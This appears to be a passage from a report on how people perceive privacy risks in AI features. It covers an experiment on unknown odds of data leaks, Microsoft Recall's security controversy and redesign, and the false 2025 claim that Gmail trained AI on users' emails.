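These sums assume that the participant would buy the product at 130 coins. Before seeing the price, each participant had to say which prices they would accept, and anyone whose limit was too low bought nothing and gained nothing. The average limit was between about 90 and 115 coins, depending on the condition and on whether the person had used the AI. Someone willing to pay 100 coins but not 130 would lose all 50 coins after a leak, so the AI basket would be worth 20 coins to them at known odds and only 10 at the most pessimistic belief. Some participants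 therefore had better financial reasons to refuse than these sums suggest. But this was also true of the neutral group, so it cannot explain why the groups behaved differently.

### Who used the AI

| Share choosing the AI basket | Lottery surcharge | Preference data could leak | Demographic data could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds (30%) | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Unknown odds (10–50%) | 56% | 42% | 34% |

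When the odds were known, the threat of a leak made no visible difference. Erlei and colleagues attributed the many refusals to ordinary caution about money, since people who chose the AI basket gave up a certain 20 coins and took a 30 per cent chance of ending up with only 5.

With unknown odds, the share of people who used the AI fell from 56 per cent to 34 per cent when their age and income could leak, and to 42 per cent when their answers to questions about patience could leak. The first drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second only just passes the usual test of significance. The difference between 34 and 42 per cent doesn't pass it, so the experiment does not show that people protect their age and income more than their answers about patience.

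Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, cannot explain the pattern by itself. The neutral group with unknown odds faced the same range of probabilities, yet used the AI at least as often as the neutral group with known odds. Unknown odds seem to have bothered people only when the possible loss came from a leak.

Each condition had only about 100 people, so the gap between any two conditions is uncertain by roughly 14 percentage points either way. A real drop of 10 points at known odds could easily have gone unnoticed. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small to detect moderate differences like this. The study gives decent evidence that unknown odds of a leak put people off, and weaker evidence that known odds do not.

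### Feeling betrayed

*Till Tech Do Us Part* defines betrayal aversion as a strong dislike for the violation of trust norms, and asks whether people feel it towards algorithms as well as human experts. Erlei and colleagues measured something similar at the end of their experiment. They asked participants how far a leak, or losing the lottery, made them feel that someone had violated their trust, that they had been betrayed and that they had made a mistake. Answers averaged about 2.8 on a five-point scale for the lottery, 3.9 for a leak of preference data and 3.7 for a leak of demographic data. People who had used the AI scored about 0.7 lower than those who had not. Many participants were imagining how they would feel, because nearly everyone answered, including people who had refused the AI and so could not have suffered a leak.

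The scores were much the same at known and unknown odds, so a dislike of betrayal doesn't explain on its own why only unknown odds reduced the use of AI. Erlei and colleagues suggest that this dislike combined with pessimism about the unknown odds. At a 30 per cent chance of a leak, the AI basket is worth 6 coins (12 cents) more than the standard one, so people would turn it down only if avoiding the threat of a leak were worth more than that to them. Someone who assumes a 50 per cent chance sees no financial advantage in the AI, so even the slightest dislike of the threat is enough to make them turn it down.

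This explanation works only if the pessimism concerns leaks in particular. Many people in the neutral groups refused the AI even though no leak threatened them, apparently out of caution about money. If unknown odds made people pessimistic in general, more of the neutral group should have refused, and they didn't. Pessimism about leaks in particular is plausible, because most people have heard of real data leaks but have no experience with an invented lottery. Rivenbark (2010), in *Uncertainty, Identification, And Privacy*, also traced privacy choices to people's beliefs about the risks and found that their attitudes to uncertainty made no significant difference. Erlei and colleagues asked participants with unknown odds to estimate the probability, but their published analysis doesn't use the answers.

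People may also react differently depending on who gets the data. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo had people play a game in which they could trust either a person or a machine that copied human choices with the same probabilities. Players trusted the person less than the machine, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to betrayal and ambiguity. In the invented shop, the data leaked only to a pricing algorithm, and Erlei and colleagues expect stronger reactions to leaks to people. Someone who has used the same email program for ten years also has more trust to lose than someone who visits an invented shop for a few minutes.

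### Bidding for a guarantee

Before participants learned whether their data had leaked, Erlei and colleagues offered them a privacy label for a second round in a new shop. The label guaranteed that no leak would occur. The neutral group could buy an exemption from the lottery instead.

The researchers used a bidding method that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. A participant bids between 0 and 30 coins, and the computer then draws a random price from the same range. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the label at the random price, not the bid. Otherwise, the participant doesn't buy the label.

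Participants do best to bid exactly what the label is worth to them, because the bid decides only whether they buy it. Suppose the label is worth 12 coins to someone. Bidding 20 could mean paying 17 for it, and bidding 5 could mean missing the chance to buy it for 8. People don't always find this obvious. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar method to measure what people would pay for a weekly chatbot subscription, and first tested their understanding by asking what two invented bidders would pay.

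In the second round, the AI basket again paid 35 coins and the standard basket 20, so the label could not be worth more than 15 coins. People who had refused the AI because of the risk should have bid the full 15, since the label would let them switch baskets safely, while those who had used the AI without protection should have bid less. At known odds, a user who cared only about money would value the label at 0.3 × 30 = 9 coins.

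The opposite happened. AI users bid an average of 17.7 coins, more than the label could be worth, and non-users bid 13.6. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay, and even overpay, for credible protection, and that vendors could therefore afford to have outsiders verify their data security.

The bids only weakly support that conclusion. They could range from 0 to 30, so anyone who did not follow the method and picked something near the middle would have bid close to the "rational" 15. Overbidding also cost little. A user who valued the label at 9 coins and bid 17.3, the average among users with known odds, would lose about two cents on average. Users bid almost as much at known odds (17.3) as at unknown odds (18.3), and the neutral group bid about as much to escape a lottery as the others bid to escape a leak, so users were probably paying to remove a possible loss, whether or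 not it involved ambiguity or private data.

The researchers let participants change their bids once they knew the outcome. People whose preference data had leaked raised their bids by 3.65 coins on average, and people whose demographic data had leaked raised theirs by 2.86. Those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. A leak seems to have bothered people in a way that an equally costly lottery loss did not.

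In the second round, 80 per cent of people with the label used the AI, compared with 43 per cent of those without it. One in five people with the label still took 20 coins when they could have had 35 safely. They may have disliked sharing data at all, doubted the guarantee or stopped paying attention.

People who had suffered a leak were also much more likely to use the AI again. Erlei and colleagues connect this with studies of people growing used to leaks or resigned to them. But only people who had used the AI in the first round could suffer a leak. The calculation does not account for this, so the result may mostly reflect some people's existing preference for the AI.

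Shoppers in an earlier experiment were much less willing to pay for privacy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Acquisti and two colleagues gave some people in a shopping mall a $10 gift card that did not link purchases to their names, and others a $12 card that did. When the researchers offered a swap, 52.1 per cent of the first group kept the anonymous card, but only 9.7 per cent of the second group gave up $2 to get an anonymous card. Erlei's participants, like the second group, began without protection and had to buy it. They may have bid more because they knew exactly what a leak would cost them, whereas the shoppers had to guess what harm a record of their purchases could do.

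### Studies that seem to point the other way

In most experiments with money, people avoid unknown odds. Erlei and colleagues note that the few studies on privacy had suggested the opposite, that people worry less about their data when the risk is vague.

One source of that idea is a 2004 survey reported in *Uncertainty, Ambiguity and Privacy* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005). It asked 119 people what they would charge a marketing company for 13 kinds of personal data, without telling them how the company would use the data. Of the 118 who answered about each item, 97 said they would never sell their US Social Security number and 67 said they would never sell the contents of their emails. The survey then offered a discount on a $500 purchase in exchange for the same data. For most kinds of data, more people agreed to the trade, and many wanted less money. Acquisti and Grossklags thought this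 contradicted the belief that people avoid ambiguity. But the company's plans were equally vague in both questions and only the form of payment changed, so the survey can show that wording affects what people ask for their data but not how ambiguity does. The sales were also hypothetical. Acquisti and Grossklags (2012) returned to the survey in *An Online Survey Experiment on Ambiguity and Privacy* and found that the participants' gender accounted for most of the difference between the two offers.

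Sachs and Schnurr (2021) gave 172 students a logic test and had them choose between two bags of coloured chips, one with a known mixture and one with an unknown mixture. A losing draw could reveal the student's test result to others. The chance of losing was about one in ten in one version and about one in two in the other. Students who did not want their result revealed preferred the known bag when a loss was unlikely and the unknown bag when it was likely. The full paper, *Privacy Risks in Digital Markets* (2022), reports the same reversal. Someone facing a known 50 per cent chance of exposure may hope that the unknown bag has better odds, while at 10 per cent there is little room for improvement.

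These results are compatible with those of Erlei and colleagues. The middle of their range, 30 per cent, lies between the two probabilities that Sachs and Schnurr used, so it is unsurprising that unknown odds made no difference in the neutral lottery. The students also had to draw from one of the bags, whereas people in the invented shop could refuse the risk, and a person can prefer the vaguer of two risks but still prefer no risk to either. Sachs and Schnurr later registered a plan to ask about 1,000 Germans to choose between two home security cameras. Only one maker would disclose how many of its cameras had been hacked. They predicted in *Privacy Risks and Ambiguity Preferences in the Internet of Things* (2022) that buyers would choose the other maker more often when the general risk was 50 per cent than when it was 10 per cent.

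The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues more broadly in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) that uncertainty encourages people to give data away. In Cofone's view, people give little weight to vague, distant harm, especially when avoiding it means reading a long policy or changing settings now. In an experiment, 357 Americans chose between a $7 Starbucks voucher, which meant publishing their name and favourite drink on a website, and a $5 voucher that kept both private. They could also wait a week for more information about the website. When waiting was free, 21.8 per cent waited, and when it cost a dollar, 14.4 per cent did. When choosing immediately cost a dollar instead, 60.8 per cent waited.

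Cofone takes this as evidence that people want to keep their options open while the risk is unclear. A simpler reading is that many people will wait a week to avoid losing a dollar, particularly since every voucher arrived on the same date. The experiment also never varied how uncertain the risk was, so it cannot show how uncertainty affects disclosure.

Still, Cofone's argument may describe a different kind of ignorance. Acquisti and Grossklags separate not knowing what could happen from not knowing how likely it is. Erlei's participants knew exactly what a leak would do to them within minutes, and lacked only the probability. Someone whose email program summarises messages may know neither the possible harm nor its odds. Unknown odds of a definite harm may put people off, but they may not consider a harm they can't picture at all. That would fit the answers Li and colleagues collected,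 in which people rarely thought of data collection when they imagined what could go wrong with a chatbot. Researchers could test this by varying how clearly they describe the harm and how precisely they state the odds.

### From coins to real software

The stakes in the invented shop were small, which could distort the results in either direction. With known odds, refusing the AI cost participants 12 cents on average, so they could act on a dislike of data sharing much more easily than someone who would have to give up an assistant that saves half an hour a day. On the other hand, the leak was only part of a game. No stranger learned anything about the participants, and experienced online workers are used to giving researchers their age and income. People would probably be more bothered if an actual stranger got their private messages.

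Participants also had to think about the risk, which software users can avoid doing. They had to answer four comprehension questions before continuing, and the shop listed the data they were about to submit. Svirsky (2025) offered people more money for a survey if they shared their Facebook profiles, and found that even people who would pay for privacy shared their data for little money when they could avoid looking at the consequences.

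Everyone could also rely completely on the label's guarantee, whereas real privacy labels are sometimes wrong. In the *IoTMarketplace* experiment, privacy ratings alone did not consistently lead shoppers to choose more private internet-connected devices. Shoppers chose the more private devices, even at a higher price, when the shop's design also addressed other obstacles to acting on privacy concerns.

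Erlei and colleagues recommend that vendors publish the probability of a leak when they know it, instead of giving generic warnings. In the experiment's shop, a stated risk of 30 per cent put off fewer people than a range with the same midpoint. That risk would be alarming in an email program, but a vendor might still gain users by publishing even a high figure. However, few vendors could give an honest figure for one person's mail, and publishing a made-up figure would be worse than publishing none.

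The AI in the shop was also opt-in, so it received participants' data only if they clicked. An uneasy participant could choose the other basket, whereas an uneasy user of an opt-out email summary has to find the setting and switch it off.

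## Microsoft Recall: an operating system that photographs the screen

Recall, a Windows feature, saves pictures of nearly everything on the screen and uses AI to make them searchable. It collects far more than the three pieces of data at stake in Erlei's invented shop. Its announcement in 2024 caused an outcry, and Microsoft spent almost a year changing the default setting, the security and the user's controls in response. The company kept the feature's purpose, so Recall is a good case for studying which parts of a perceived risk a vendor can reduce through redesign.

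### What Recall does

Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip designed for AI. According to an early Microsoft support page, it takes a snapshot every five seconds if the screen has changed since the last one. A constantly changing screen would produce 5,760 snapshots in an eight-hour day. Recall doesn't record sound or continuous video.

AI models on the PC extract the text in the snapshots, recognise what the images show and build an index that the user can search by describing something half remembered. Microsoft's example was the name of a Korean restaurant that a friend had mentioned. Recall finds the moment when the name was on the screen and can take the user back to the original message or page. It mostly uses AI to recognise and sort content, not to generate it. Search results are pictures of the user's own screen, so a mistake does less harm than it would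 in an email summary, and the main worry is who else might see the pictures.

### The announcement and the delay

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* compared it to a photographic memory and promised "privacy you can trust". The first Copilot+ PCs were to go on sale on 18 June. Within two days of the announcement, privacy regulators were questioning the company, according to *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* (Meyer, 2024).

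Security researchers found that early versions of Recall protected their stored data poorly. A June 2024 news article, *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, reported that someone without administrator rights could access the screenshots of any user on the same PC. Recall also did little or nothing to remove sensitive information from the screenshots. Alexander Hagenah, an executive at SIX, a Swiss company that runs stock exchange infrastructure, released a tool called TotalRecall to demonstrate the weakness.

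Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (7 June 2024) announced that Recall would be opt-in instead of opt-out. Users would have to prove their identity through Windows Hello, which checks a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Microsoft also added encryption. On 13 June, Microsoft dropped the general release planned for the following week and limited Recall to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows.

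Microsoft backed down before Recall reached ordinary customers, so the alarm was about what could happen rather than an actual leak. The researchers' demonstrations worked much like the accidents that Slovic's participants rated for signal value, because they were evidence about every Copilot+ PC and about how carefully Microsoft had designed the feature.

### The redesign and the release

*Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (Microsoft, September 2024) describes the new design. Windows now encrypts every snapshot and decrypts it only inside an isolated part of the computer's memory that even the PC's administrator cannot access. Users must confirm their identity to open Recall or change its settings, and the permission expires after a time. A filter, on by default, is meant to leave out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers. Users can exclude apps and websites,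 choose how long Recall keeps snapshots, or uninstall it. Microsoft's security team spent months testing the design, and an outside company reviewed it and tried to break in. Microsoft did not name that company or publish its findings in the announcement.

Insiders began receiving the preview in November 2024. Experts found the new security promising but doubted that it addressed every concern, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft enhanced Recall security, but will it be enough?*. Microsoft released Recall, still labelled a preview, to owners of Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025 and planned to release it in Europe later that year. Microsoft removes Recall by default from computers that an organisation manages.

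The filters have gaps, some of which Microsoft acknowledges in *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Excluding a website works only in supported browsers, and parts of an excluded site can still appear in a snapshot, for example in the browser's history. When the technology site The Register tested the filter for sensitive information in August 2025, Recall left out card details and bank account numbers but captured the screens showing the account's balance and deposits, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*.

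### Microsoft's case for keeping the data on the PC

Microsoft has defended Recall in much the same way since its launch. It says the snapshots belong to the user and stay on the user's computer, where the AI analyses them offline. It also says it can't see them, doesn't use them to train the AI that runs on Copilot+ PCs and doesn't share them with other companies. Employers can stop staff from using Recall but can't turn on snapshot saving for them.

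Recall does not send its images of the screen to a company's servers, so it avoids a risk that an assistant sending the same images would carry. This is a strong answer to fears about the vendor, and it settles for Recall the questions about storage and training that email summaries leave open.

Local storage protects less against anyone who can already use the PC, or against malicious software running on it. Both could read the original record, even though Microsoft never received any snapshots. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) also pointed out that processing data on the device does not make a feature safe by itself, because local AI with enough access could still build a profile of the user for advertisers.

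### Other software makers block it

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, began blocking Recall on Windows 11 in May 2025, a month after the release. It used a marker that streaming services put on their windows to stop people copying films, which makes Windows leave a blank space in screenshots where the chat would be. The marker blocks every kind of screenshot and can interfere with software that reads the screen aloud to blind people. According to jlund, Signal had no better option because Microsoft had given apps like Signal no setting to block only Recall.

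Browsers could keep their pages out of Recall because it ignores private browsing windows. Sahib, Brave's head of privacy and security, explained in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* that the browser now tells Windows that all its tabs are private. Sahib was especially concerned about violence between intimate partners, where the person who wants to see the record may live in the same house. The ad blocker AdGuard also began blocking Recall in July 2025, and its makers called the idea of background screen capture "unsettling", as quoted in Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*.

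These companies sell or promote privacy, and Brave competes with Microsoft's own browser, so their objections do not show what ordinary users think. The number of people using the blocks does not show this either, because all the blocks are on by default.

Signal's block shows a limit of opt-in. The owner of a PC can agree to Recall, but friends whose messages appear on the screen have not agreed to it and can't change that computer's settings. Signal protects them by turning the block on for everyone.

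### A dispute about security, and a possible successor

Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026. He accepted that Microsoft had secured the stored snapshots well, but found them less well protected once the user had unlocked them and Recall passed them on for display. He reported this to Microsoft on 6 March. The company classed the finding as "not a vulnerability", and he published a new tool in April. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*, a Microsoft spokesman said that the access Hagenah demonstrated did "not represent a bypass of a security boundary". The spokesman added that permission to read the snapshots expires and that Recall limits repeated requests.

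The two sides disagree mainly about what Recall promised. Microsoft's security boundary keeps out other people and anyone who hasn't verified their identity, but it allows software that the user runs after signing in. Hagenah argued that this software may be malicious. In 2024, Microsoft described the time limit as a restriction on malware that tried to "ride along" with the user's sign-in. A user who read that could reasonably have expected more protection than Microsoft now claims to offer.

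The distinction became less clear as the news spread. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents that includes an entry titled *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026). The AI-written summary mentions the weak point in delivery, but someone who reads only the headline will think that the redesign failed.

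Microsoft may have reached a similar conclusion for its own reasons. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said the company thought Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name.

In October 2026 reporters found an unannounced Microsoft app called Project Pantheon, or Context Vault. It saves only the web pages, files, screenshots and recordings that the user selects, and lets the user search them with AI (Huculak, *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, 2026). This mostly prevents unintended pictures, although users have to remember to save what they may want later. But the test version can use AI models in the cloud and let other companies' AI tools read what the user has saved, which weakens the argument that the data stays on the PC. Microsoft has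 not confirmed that it will release the app or that it will replace Recall. A German news item from November, *Windows 11* (2026), reported that Microsoft apparently plans to offer Recall itself more widely after some changes.

### Which traits the redesign changed

The table below rates Recall on the traits that make up dread and unknown risk. The ratings are estimates based on the published design and critics' reactions, not survey answers. Severity replaces the original scale about fatal accidents because Recall is unlikely to kill anyone directly.

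| Trait | As announced, May 2024 | As released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dread** | | |
| Involuntary | High: on unless turned off | Low for the PC's owner, high for people whose messages appear |
| Uncontrollable | Medium: users could pause and delete, but other software could read the record | Low to medium: identity check, encryption, removal |
| Severe if it goes wrong | High | High, though the filter removes some of the worst items |
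| Harms many people at once | Medium | Low |
| Dreaded at gut level | High | High |
| **Unknown risk** | | |
| New | High | High |
| Unobservable | Medium: an icon shows recording, but theft is invisible | Medium |
| Harm comes later | High | High |
| Unknown to users | High | High |
| Unknown to experts | High | Low to medium |

Choice changed the most, because of one setting. Encryption and the identity check also improved control, and made it harder for one malicious program to gather many people's records. Experts learned more because Microsoft published the design and researchers could test it. The 2026 dispute is partly a result of this knowledge, since both sides agree on how Recall behaves.

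The harm a theft could do hardly changed, because the index that makes Recall useful also makes it dangerous. Thousands of unsorted pictures would be tedious to look through. The index lets the owner find a restaurant in seconds, and would let a thief find a diagnosis or a salary just as fast. Microsoft can make theft less likely, but any change that made a stolen index harmless would also stop Recall from being useful.

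A snapshot taken today may still do harm a year from now, after a couple separates or someone sells the laptop, unless the owner has set Recall to delete snapshots sooner. The explanation of the encryption is clear enough for a security specialist, but few users will read about isolated memory before deciding whether to turn the feature on, so most will still not know how their snapshots are protected.

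How much these changes should lower perceived risk depends on whether lack of choice and lack of control are part of the same factor as dread. The earlier studies gave different answers. If they are, giving people choice and control should make Recall feel much less threatening. If they form a separate factor, as in part of the Buffalo study, people may resent Recall less but still find it creepy. The makers of the ad blocker AdGuard objected to background capture itself, even after Microsoft had made it opt-in. Their objection fits the second possibility, but it doesn't show how the public feels.

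### Browser history and cloud backup

People already keep records that could embarrass or harm them, and these seem to cause much less alarm.

| | Browser history | Cloud backup | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Titles and addresses of web pages | Copies of files and photos | Pictures of nearly anything on the screen |
| Where | On the PC, and often on the vendor's servers | On the vendor's servers | On the PC |
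| How it usually starts | Automatically | The user accepts it during set-up | The user turns it on |
| Keeps things the user never saved | Only the fact of a visit | Rarely | Yes |

By some measures Recall is safer than a backup service or browser history. A break-in at a backup company could expose many customers at once, whereas each Recall record is on a separate computer. Browsers record history by default. If people judged these records only by where the data is and who chose to keep it, they should worry more about the backup than about Recall.

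Familiarity probably explains part of the difference. Browser histories have existed since the 1990s, and many users know how to clear them or open a private window. Italian workers surveyed by Carbone and colleagues gave browsing the lowest dread score of seven digital hazards, though they were rating the activity and not the record it leaves. The purpose of a backup is also easy to grasp, since most people know someone who has lost a phone.

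Recall also keeps things that people meant to be temporary, such as a disappearing message or a medical result they looked at once and closed, whereas a backup mostly holds what its owner meant to keep. Data collection is hard to overlook here because it is what the feature does and people can picture their own screens, whereas few people thought of it when they imagined a chatbot going wrong.

### Losing trust and winning it back

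Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, presented evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He and his colleagues asked 103 students to rate how much each of 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. The only good news with much effect was that a local board had received legal power to close the plant. Slovic gave several reasons. Failures are specific events, while safe operation is mostly the absence of events. People also find sources of bad news more believable, and those who distrust an institution avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

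Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, later asked people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the greater effect overall, but the effect depended on what people already believed about the food. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from sceptics discounting good news. Like the students, these participants were judging invented events.

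A money game gives better evidence about how trust recovers, because the researchers could watch it fall and rise. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) had participants decide over several rounds how much money to entrust to a partner who at first let them down. Trust recovered when the partner then behaved well for several rounds, and it recovered faster when the partner promised to change. It never fully recovered when the partner had lied to them.

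Recall broadly fits the claim. Microsoft changed the feature 18 days after announcing it, and a year later Sahib credited the company for its improvements but wrote that the first announcement "does not inspire confidence". TechRadar's *I'll believe it when I see it* describes Windows users in early 2026 as sceptical even of reports that Microsoft would cut back on AI. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that the first reactions to Context Vault were also rather negative, although it doesn't photograph the screen automatically.

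But nobody in these accounts measured trust before the announcement, after it and after the redesign. Some of the continuing opposition has little to do with lost trust. Signal's developers would have reason to keep private chats out of a searchable archive even if they trusted Microsoft completely. Researchers kept finding weaknesses, so some people may have stayed wary because they were well informed. Microsoft was also adding buttons for Copilot, its AI assistant, to programs such as Notepad, which annoyed many users for other reasons.

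The money game suggests that whether people saw the first version as careless or dishonest matters more than speed. Microsoft had called the record completely private while researchers were showing that it wasn't. A few years without a leak might win over someone who took this for a mistake, but someone who took it for a lie might never be won over.

### How many people use it

Since Recall is opt-in, the number of people who turned it on would be some evidence of acceptance, but Microsoft gave no such number when it released the feature. The available figures show how common the computers are, not how many owners use Recall. Microsoft reported in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) that Copilot+ PCs made up 15 per cent of the premium laptops sold in the United States in the last quarter of 2024. GeekWire (2026) put the share of Windows 11 PCs able to run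 Recall at under 10 per cent in April 2026.

Low use of Recall would not necessarily mean that people fear it. In the German survey, differences in perceived benefit mattered about twice as much as differences in perceived risk, but nearly all the public argument about Recall has been about risk. Microsoft's evidence of benefit is a test it paid for, in which people using Recall found and reopened a PowerPoint presentation in up to 70 per cent less time. That figure is a best case, and people who rarely lose presentations would not save this time.

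A small survey about a different product suggests that people can be both concerned and interested. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that stores conversations to help people remember them, surveyed 50 people. Forty-six were at least slightly concerned about privacy, and 32 answered yes or maybe to an assistant that listens with their consent, so at least 28 gave both answers. In their own words, participants worried more about data security and unauthorised access than about wrong answers, unlike the Americans asked about chatbots.

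## Gmail's smart features and a mistaken alarm about AI training

Many of Recall's critics had found real faults, so Microsoft could answer them by redesigning it. Google was in a different position in November 2025, when a warning spread that Gmail had begun using people's private messages to train AI. Google denied it, and a security company that had repeated the warning corrected its article within two days. Users could not check either claim themselves, because nothing on the screen shows whether a company is training a model on their messages.

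### An unclear setting

Gmail's "smart features" include Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence, and cards that track parcels. Google describes three settings for them on its help pages. Gemini, Google's AI model and assistant, appears in the second.

| Setting | Where Google may use the data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | In those three products | Smart Compose, summary cards |
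| Smart features in Google Workspace | Across Google's office programs | Flights from Gmail appear in the calendar, Gemini refers to stored files |
| Smart features in other Google products | Elsewhere in Google | Restaurant bookings appear in Maps, tickets in Wallet |

The first setting is separate from the other two, so a user who wants everything off has to go to two places. Turning the features off also removes conveniences that few people think of as AI, such as automatic sorting of the inbox into categories.

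Tom's Guide's *The internet is saying AI is training off your Gmail account* quotes the text beside the first setting, which says that users who turn it on "agree to let Gmail, Chat, and Meet use your content and activity" to provide smart features and personalise their experience. A user could take this to mean that Gmail looks up a flight number and puts it on a card, or that Google trains a model on the message containing it. Google had recently reworded and moved the settings, so people who came across them thought they were new.

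The settings had in fact come to cover more. Brinkmann (2025) reported in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* that Google had built Gemini into the smart features that year. Users who had accepted the features earlier for sentence suggestions now had an AI assistant under the same setting. Google could truthfully say that it had not turned the setting on or off for them, but they could still feel that Google had opted them in to something.

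### Two messengers with one piece of evidence

On 19 November Dave Jones, who makes videos about technology, posted a warning on X to all Gmail users. He wrote that Google had automatically opted them in to let Gmail "access all your private messages & attachments to train AI models". He told them to turn off the settings in two places and asked them to share the post.

Social amplification is the process by which messengers, called stations, make a risk seem larger or smaller. Jones was the first station in this case, and he replaced the purpose given in the setting with a different one.

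Malwarebytes, which sells security software, published an article the next day. Makologics' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to train its AI* has a copy of the original text. The article said the change had "reportedly" happened, without identifying the reports, but the headline omitted that qualifier. The article also said Google made the change because it wanted to power new Gmail features with Gemini. Windows Report's *Google is Quietly Letting Gmail Read Your Emails for AI Training* then cited both Malwarebytes and Jones.

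All three reports of the claim depended on one ambiguous sentence in Gmail's settings. TechSpot traced the claims by Jones and Malwarebytes to the wording of the settings, and Windows Report relied on those two. A reader who saw all three might have mistaken them for independent confirmation.

Malwarebytes was easy to trust because it knows about security and does not belong to Google. It also benefits when people worry about privacy. Its article ended with an advertisement for its VPN, which hides a user's internet traffic but does not affect what Gmail does with messages. But self-interest cannot fully explain the article, because the company soon published an embarrassing correction.

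Jones's post reached 7.9 million viewers, according to PPC Land, and received almost 150,000 likes. PC Gamer's *'These reports are misleading'* concluded that hundreds of thousands of people had believed the claim, but a like is weak evidence of belief. Someone unsure of the claim could still share it, because the warning would protect their friends if it was true and would lead a few of them to lose their inbox categories if it was false.

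The likes are better evidence of interest. Few participants in the Waso survey had thought of data collection, but Gmail users took an interest in it once someone warned them about specific data, their own mail, and they didn't have to think of the risk themselves.

### A denial from an interested party

Google replied on X late on 21 November that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years and that "we do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model" (quoted in BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*). Malwarebytes revised its article the next day. In the new version, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"* (2025), the company wrote that it had added to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding" and that Google's documentation did not support the claim about training. The fact-checking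 site Snopes reached the same conclusion, according to WTOP (2026).

Many people were inclined to doubt Google anyway. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2026, 59 per cent of US adults lacked confidence that US companies would use AI responsibly. In Ipsos surveys across about 30 countries, 50 per cent of people in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2024 trusted companies using AI to keep their personal data safe. None of these surveys asked about Google or Gmail, so they show general trust in companies that use AI, not how many people rejected Google's denial.

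How much a denial should change someone's mind depends on whether the company would have issued it anyway. Suppose a user thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and that Google would deny a false claim 95 per cent of the time. If the user thinks Google would deny a true claim 80 per cent of the time, then after the denial the probability that the claim is true is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.46

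which is hardly lower than before. If the user thinks that Google would risk a flat lie only 10 per cent of the time, the answer is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 0.10. The same sentence from Google can therefore reassure one reasonable person and leave another where they started.

There are reasons to prefer the lower figure. Google's statement was specific, and lying could cost the company a lot in court. Google (2026) also repeated the statement in more detail in April 2026, though this is still the company's own account. It wrote that it does not train Gemini or its other foundational models on personal emails, and that Gemini in Gmail keeps no data after it finishes a task such as summarising a message.

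Google's denial was also narrower than Jones's accusation, because it addressed only Gemini and Jones had written about "AI models". While smart features are on, Google may use people's data to improve those features. It gives the example of Smart Compose, an AI feature that predicts text, which it developed with the help of aggregated Gmail data. Google adds that what it learns this way may persist after a user turns the setting off. People who understood "training AI" to include this use of data were partly right, although the practice was old and Jones had presented it as new.

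### Where emails do reach training and advertising

A different feature, Personal Intelligence, does use the contents of emails to train generative AI. Google began offering it in early 2026. It lets users connect Gmail and Google Photos to Gemini or to Google's search services, so that someone planning a trip can get restaurant suggestions near the hotel named in a booking email.

| Use of email | How it starts | Does Google train AI on it? | Can it shape ads? |
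|---|---|---|---|
| Smart features | On or off by default, depending on the country | Google may use it to improve these features | No |
| Gemini in Gmail | Comes with the smart features | Google says no | No |
| Gmail connected to Search | The user connects it | Yes, on summaries, excerpts and inferences | Yes, since October 2026 |

Google says in its help page on connecting these apps that it trains generative AI on the summaries and excerpts that Search makes from emails while answering questions, but not "directly" on the inbox. If an email is short or very relevant, the summary "may just be the email". Human reviewers see some of this material, after steps to remove personal information. Disconnecting Gmail does not delete what is already in the user's search history. Google advises people not to connect apps that hold confidential information they wouldn't want used for training.

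That fits Google's general promise in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* not to train the models behind Gemini and Search on Workspace data "without permission". Connecting the apps counts as permission.

Google added a similar condition to its rule on advertising. Its privacy policy used to state that Google did not show personalised ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. The version of 16 October 2026 added an exception for users who choose to share this content with other parts of Google that show personalised ads. Sood (2026), in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, pointed out that someone may be happy for Google to use an email to answer a question but not to choose an ad.

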